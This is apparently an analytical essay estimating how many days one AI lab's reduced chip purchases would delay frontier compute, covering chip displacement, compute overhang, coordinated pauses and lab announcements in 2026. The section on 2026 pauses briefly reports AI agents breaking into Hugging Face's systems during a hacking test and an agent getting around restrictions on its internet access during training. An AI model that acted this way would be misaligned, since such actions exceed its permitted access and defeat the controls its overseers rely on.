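In this illustration, one lab plans to buy 12 per cent of the AI compute sold in a year, and all the frontier labs together plan to buy 45 per cent. These figures are invented but close to Epoch AI's estimates of how much of the world's running compute OpenAI and the five largest labs used at the end of 2025. The lab then cancels half its orders, or 6 per cent of the year's total.

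The net-addition formula also applies to cancelled orders. With a demand elasticity of 1, production falls by a sixth of the cancelled order if the supply elasticity is 0.2, and by two thirds if it is 2. The smaller fall is more realistic in the short run and the larger one in the long run.

Other frontier labs take 40 per cent of the chips that producers still make. This is about what they would get if the remaining buyers shared the chips in proportion to their existing purchases, since they buy 33 of the remaining 88 per cent. The first five rows of the table show percentages of the compute that producers had planned to sell that year.

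| | Production falls by 1/6 of the order | Production falls by 2/3 of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled order | 6 | 6 |
| Chips that nobody makes | 1 | 4 |
| Chips that go to other frontier labs | 2 | 0.8 |
| Chips that go to other users | 3 | 1.2 |
| New compute at all frontier labs | 41 instead of 45 | 39.8 instead of 45 |
| Fall in frontier labs' new compute | 8.9% | 11.6% |

The world's new compute falls by only 1 or 4 per cent, but the frontier labs' falls by about 9 or 12 per cent. To turn this into time, let g be the factor by which compute grows each year and k the factor by which the lab's decision permanently changes it. Compute then reaches every later level earlier or later by:

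time shift in years = ln(k) / ln(g)

If production falls by a sixth of the order, k is 41/45, or 0.911. At fourfold yearly growth, the shift is −0.093 / 1.386, or −0.067 years, a delay of about 25 days. If production falls by two thirds of the order, the delay is about 32 days. For the world as a whole, at threefold yearly growth, the delays in these two cases are about 3 and 14 days.

The supply elasticity has little effect on how many chips the frontier labs get. Who buys the freed chips matters more, because a chip bought by a company that ranks advertisements is as unavailable to the frontier labs as one TSMC never made.

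| Share of freed chips that other frontier labs take | Delay if production falls by 1/6 of the order | Delay if production falls by 2/3 of the order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 days | 38 days |
| 40% | 25 days | 32 days |
| 70% | 15 days | 28 days |
| All | 6 days | 25 days |

One lab's decision to buy fewer chips causes no delay at the frontier only if chip production doesn't fall at all and rival labs take every freed chip. The claim that scarcity makes one lab's restraint ineffective therefore depends on both conditions.

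These delays also depend on the lab keeping its orders at half the planned level. The delay then settles at 25 or 32 days, because compute still grows fourfold a year from a slightly lower base. If the lab halves its orders for one year and then returns to its old plan, the delay shrinks quickly. In the case where production falls by a sixth of the order, frontier compute is 18 days behind at the end of that year, 4 days behind a year later and 1 day behind the year after that.

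### If methods improve too

The delay is shorter if methods also improve, because effective compute grows faster and makes up the loss sooner. If methods become three times as efficient each year while compute grows fourfold, effective compute grows twelvefold (g = 12), and the delays fall from 25 and 32 days to 14 and 18 days.

That calculation assumes that researchers would find the same methods with fewer chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes instead that progress in methods depends on the compute available for experiments. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI agents' time horizon. An agent's time horizon is how long a person needs for the software tasks that the agent completes half the time. In one scenario, a slowdown in compute delays agents that can handle month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. Both dates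 are probably too late, because the forecast starts from a seven-month doubling time for time horizons, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

If methods do depend on compute in this way, counting them doesn't shorten the delay in the long run. Suppose the threefold gain from methods comes entirely from the fourfold growth in compute. A permanent 8.9 per cent cut in compute then eventually makes methods about 7 per cent less efficient than they would otherwise be, so effective compute falls by about 15 per cent. Effective compute grows twelvefold a year, so making up that 15 per cent takes 25 days, the same delay as when methods aren't counted.

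*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* acknowledges that its model's assumption is disputable. The assumption rules out the software-only acceleration that Davidson considers possible. Barnett found that about half of past innovations would have fitted within strict compute caps, which also suggests that methods depend only partly on compute. If so, the delay is between 14 and 25 days when production falls by a sixth of the order, and between 18 and 32 days when it falls by two thirds of it.

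Slower growth in compute lengthens the delays. If AI runs short of wafers to take from other products and compute grows only 2.4-fold a year, the same cancelled orders cause delays of 39 and 51 days, leaving methods aside. At 1.7-fold growth the delays are 64 and 84 days. A lab's decision to buy less therefore delays the frontier more when everyone finds it hard to add chips.

### When the leading lab gets the chips

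All these estimates treat the frontier labs as one developer with pooled compute. That is reasonable if the labs quickly copy each other's methods. But a single lab has to train the first model with a given capability, and that lab may benefit if a rival buys less compute.

Suppose a lab behind the leader halves its orders, and the leader was going to buy 15 per cent of the year's new compute. Suppose also that the leader gets half of the freed chips that go to other frontier labs. If production falls by a sixth of the cancelled order, the leader gets 16 per cent instead of 15. With its compute growing fourfold a year, it then reaches each later level of compute about 17 days sooner. If production falls by two thirds of the cancelled order, fewer chips are freed and the leader gains 7 days. In both cases, the cut slows the frontier labs as a group but brings the next record sooner.

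The result is very different if the leader halves its orders. At fourfold annual growth, a lab with half its planned compute eventually falls half a year behind schedule. If the second lab is three months behind the leader and gains 17 days from the freed chips, it reaches the same level about two and a half months after the leader would have. The leader's lead over the second lab therefore limits how long the leader can delay frontier AI by acting alone.

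*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader that stops completely. The follower starts six months behind and overtakes it after about 12 months. The model isn't independent evidence for that number, because its designers adjusted the follower's speed, among other things, to produce it. The model is more useful for comparing strategies. In the baseline, the probability of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent if both sides race, 29 per cent if the leader pauses alone and uses the time for safety research, and 6.7 per cent if both keep to a two-year pause. If AI development takes twice as long at full speed, the three figures are 87, 49 and 26 per cent. The percentages depend on assumed levels of danger, but a joint pause does much better than a solitary one in both versions.

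### Whether others would do it anyway

In the worked example, other buyers can take the freed chips but otherwise keep the same plans. Some people argue that rivals will soon do whatever a careful lab declines to do, so its restraint achieves almost nothing.

Christiano made a similar argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He thought that RLHF added little to the value of AI products at first, and that the more valuable it became, the more certain it was that somebody else would have developed it anyway. Conjecture replied in February 2023 that this overestimates how readily others in the field would have done so. It argued that few researchers worked at the cutting edge and that they faced little market pressure before ChatGPT, so another researcher could have taken a long time to develop an idea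 that seemed obvious to one of them.

Conjecture's reply is stronger for methods than for chips. Nobody can know how many others are close to finding an undiscovered method, but the queue for chips in 2026 was long and well documented, so a seller could expect to replace a cancelled order quickly. The new customer would keep the factories busy but might not use the chips as the old one would have. Only another frontier lab with a competitive training recipe could replace the original buyer's training run.

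People made the same argument about whole companies in online debates in 2023. Some thought that if OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic closed, nobody would pursue human-level AI with the same determination, because their founders had believed in it long before it looked profitable. Others answered that several people had invented the telephone at nearly the same time, and that a growing supply of chips would keep attracting new developers. Whoever was right then, closing those companies is much less likely to leave a lasting gap now that SpaceX's AI division alone invests $16.4 billion in a quarter.

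Conjecture also warned that small accelerations add up. With chip orders, the combined effect can exceed the sum of the separate estimates. Suppose five labs each buy 9 per cent of the year's new compute. If one of them halves its orders and production falls by a sixth of the cancelled amount, frontier compute falls by 6.7 per cent, a delay of 18 days. Five such estimates add up to 91 days, but if all five labs halve their orders, frontier compute halves and the delay is half a year, about twice the sum.

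The separate estimates miss so much partly because each assumes the other four labs would take some of the freed chips, which they won't do if they are also cutting their orders. Each further cut is also a larger share of what remains. The five labs can therefore be wrong to conclude that restraint is pointless, even if each is right that its own restraint would gain less than three weeks.

Conjecture's claim about compounding is less convincing. A commenter on Conjecture's essay, who had worked on AI alignment at DeepMind, pointed out that the "small" increase in the essay's graph brings catastrophe forward by a third to a half of the remaining time. The commenter added that exponential growth doesn't make that shift any larger later on.

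Conjecture answered with an example about money: if a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion that grows at 20 per cent a year, it leads to far more than $2 billion after ten years. The extra money would grow to about $12.4 billion. But if the field already had $100 billion growing at the same rate, that would become about $619 billion, and the extra money would still add about 2 per cent. By the formula ln(k) / ln(g), with k = 1.02 and g = 1.2, the extra money puts the field's funding about 40 days ahead, both at the start and ten years later.

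### Whether slower progress now means faster progress later

Christiano also argued in 2023 that faster progress now tends to make later progress slower, so speeding up today's AI by a year might bring the most powerful systems only half a year closer. Some things that drive progress respond only partly when AI looks better. Investors raise their spending gradually, students take years to train, and companies need time to build products, so when one part of the field gets ahead, it has to wait for the others.

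By the same reasoning, faster progress later would partly make up for a delay now. Christiano also thought that time close to the arrival of dangerous AI was worth more than time in 2023, because safety researchers would have more relevant systems to study and governments would take the risk more seriously. If a later year is worth twice as much, losing one year now and getting half a year back later would balance out. Even so, he thought faster progress had probably been helpful on balance until about GPT-3, in 2020, and harmful since.

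The figure of one half was a guess. For progress in software that turns language models into agents, he thought it reasonable to estimate that anywhere from none to nine tenths of the time would come back later. Preliminary and unpublished work at AI Impacts, a research group, found that large advances in AI and other technologies did not seem to change the rate of progress that followed. The data set was small and the analysis informal, but the findings don't support a large effect.

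Christiano treated chips as a special case. If AI labs bought all the existing GPUs, he wrote, they would get an immediate boost from larger training runs, but the next boost would have to wait for TSMC to make more chips, and the one after that for new factories. This suggests that progress would slow after a buying spree. But he thought that getting more or better chips into the world a day sooner would bring powerful AI closer by more than a day.

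This distinction matches the one between displacement and net addition. A lab that outbids an advertising company uses up an opportunity that frontier labs could have taken later, whereas an order that causes a factory to open early adds capacity that other developers can build on. In the worked example, if production falls by a sixth of the cancelled order, frontier labs lose chips equal to 4 per cent of the year's compute. Three quarters of those chips still exist in other companies' data centres, and frontier labs might later rent them or outbid others for them. If production falls by two thirds of the order, less than a quarter of the lost chips exist, so the labs can recover much less of the delay.

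In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman sets out more general conditions under which a policy limiting training compute leads to unusually fast progress later. The limit must end suddenly or labs must find a way around it, and labs must then be able to largely catch up to where they would have been without it. A limit might end suddenly because it expires, a court strikes it down, or a government becomes alarmed by a foreign rival.

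Stein-Perlman doubts that labs could catch up completely. A lab would do better at a training run with 10²⁸ operations if it had completed one with 10²⁷ a year earlier, because its engineers would have learned from the smaller run. AI also brings in revenue, attracts investors and staff, and helps with research, all of which contribute to later progress. A lab that has missed these benefits can't acquire them all as soon as the limit ends.

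A single lab that cuts its orders can easily meet the first condition, because it can start ordering again without anyone having to repeal a rule. The second condition is harder to meet in a tight market, where the lab would have to wait behind other buyers.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calculates how quickly a lab could catch up under ideal conditions. Its compute grows exponentially at rate γ. It stops development at date z for a period δ, while its compute keeps growing, and then resumes. A milestone that it would have reached at date t₀ now arrives at date t_p:

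e^(γt_p) = e^(γt₀) + e^(γz)(e^(γδ) − 1)

The last term is the research capacity the lab gave up during the pause. This shortfall is the same for every later milestone, but the lab has more compute each month to make it up. With fourfold yearly growth and a six-month pause, the lab reaches its next milestone six months late. A milestone due one year after the pause began arrives about two months late, and one due after two years arrives 16 days late. The later milestones therefore come closer together than they would have without the pause, which is what worries people about an overhang.

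This depends on the lab buying chips throughout the pause. If it also adds no compute for six months and then resumes its old rate of growth, it starts again where it stopped and reaches every later milestone six months late. A lab that wants a lasting delay therefore has to stop both buying and training. Other companies can also create the overhang by buying chips that the lab later rents. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to less than 6 after both sides have kept to a pause for two years.

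RobertM, who writes on the forum LessWrong, argued in 2023 that chips would not simply pile up during a pause, because chip designers and manufacturers invest in response to demand from AI labs. If labs stopped large training runs, they would need less hardware, suppliers would spend less on research and factories, and fewer people would enter the field. Labs might then need almost as long to use up the overhang as they would have taken without a pause. He thought the chip shortage at the time supported this, because it suggested suppliers were cautious even in a boom.

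One reader answered with a calculation. If Nvidia released three new generations of graphics cards during a three-year pause, each four times as fast as the last, a given budget would buy 64 times as much compute. Better methods might multiply effective compute by another 64, and labs might double their spending each year, which would add a factor of eight. The first training run after the pause would then use about 32,000 times as much effective compute as the last one before it.

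That is far too high, judging by more careful estimates of these rates. Performance per dollar has grown about 1.3-fold a year, or 2.2-fold in three years. With threefold yearly gains from methods and the reader's assumption about spending, the jump would be about 475-fold. That would still be very abrupt, but the estimate holds only if spending and research continue as if there had been no pause, and RobertM argues that they wouldn't.

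The same reader objected that Nvidia also sold graphics cards for video games and that companies would still want chips to run existing models. The first objection is now much weaker, since data centres provided 93 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026. The second is stronger, because inference now uses so much compute. TSMC also bases its plans partly on the data centres its customers are building, which is consistent with RobertM's argument. A long pause by all the frontier labs would probably reduce investment in chips substantially. If one lab cut its orders while others were waiting a year for GPUs, the effect would be much smaller and would come mostly from the long-term commitments that lab stopped making.

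### Pausing in 2026

Labs discussed slowing down more openly in 2026 than before, and some stopped parts of their work. In February, Anthropic changed its conditions for a pause with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. It had previously promised to stop developing models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

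The new condition fits the estimates for a lab that acts alone. A leader can delay the first arrival of a capability by up to the length of its lead, while a follower that buys less may just leave more chips for the leader. But only one lab at a time can have a significant lead, so if every lab adopted Anthropic's condition, at most one would pause at a time, and in a close race none would. The condition doesn't account for the much longer delay that the labs could achieve together.

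Amodei addressed that problem in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the labs, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). A few days later, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

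Evaluators can find reasons to stop a training run, but having them doesn't reduce the number of chips a lab buys. By November, Anthropic expected to pay SpaceX about two and a half times the original monthly fee for computing capacity. A lab doesn't contradict itself by calling for joint restraint while it keeps buying until it has an agreement, since cutting its own orders first would gain little time. From outside, though, its purchases look the same as those of a lab that doesn't intend to slow down.

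OpenAI stopped some of its training. In July, during a test of their hacking abilities, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, the company said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a narrower pause, in which the company stopped some of its riskier reinforcement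 learning for several weeks.

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped using chips for certain purposes but didn't announce that they would buy fewer, so their pauses were more like the one in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* than the worked example. If a lab stopped all development for two weeks while its compute kept growing fourfold a year, a milestone due a year later would arrive less than four days late. OpenAI's August pause covered only part of its work, so by this calculation its lasting effect was probably smaller. The September pause was broader, and OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, so the effect depends on how long the pause lasted.

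No known published account shows what OpenAI did with the chips during these pauses. The company may have used them to serve customers with less capable models, moved them to safety research or other experiments, or left some idle. No known account shows that it returned capacity to a cloud provider or rented it to another lab. Its contracts run for years, so a pause of a few weeks would have given it little reason to do either.

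Colossus 1 is the best-documented case of a frontier lab giving up a large block of compute, although xAI did so to earn money rather than to slow down. Anthropic took the whole data centre, and SpaceX rented other GPUs to Google. Both times the capacity went to a company with a frontier lab, which suggests that the worked example's figure of 40 per cent may be too low for large clusters. If other frontier labs took all the freed chips, halving one lab's orders would cause a delay of 6 to 25 days instead of 25 to 32. But two deals are very little evidence, and journalists are more likely to report a lease to Anthropic or Google than the sale of a few thousand GPUs to a little-known company.
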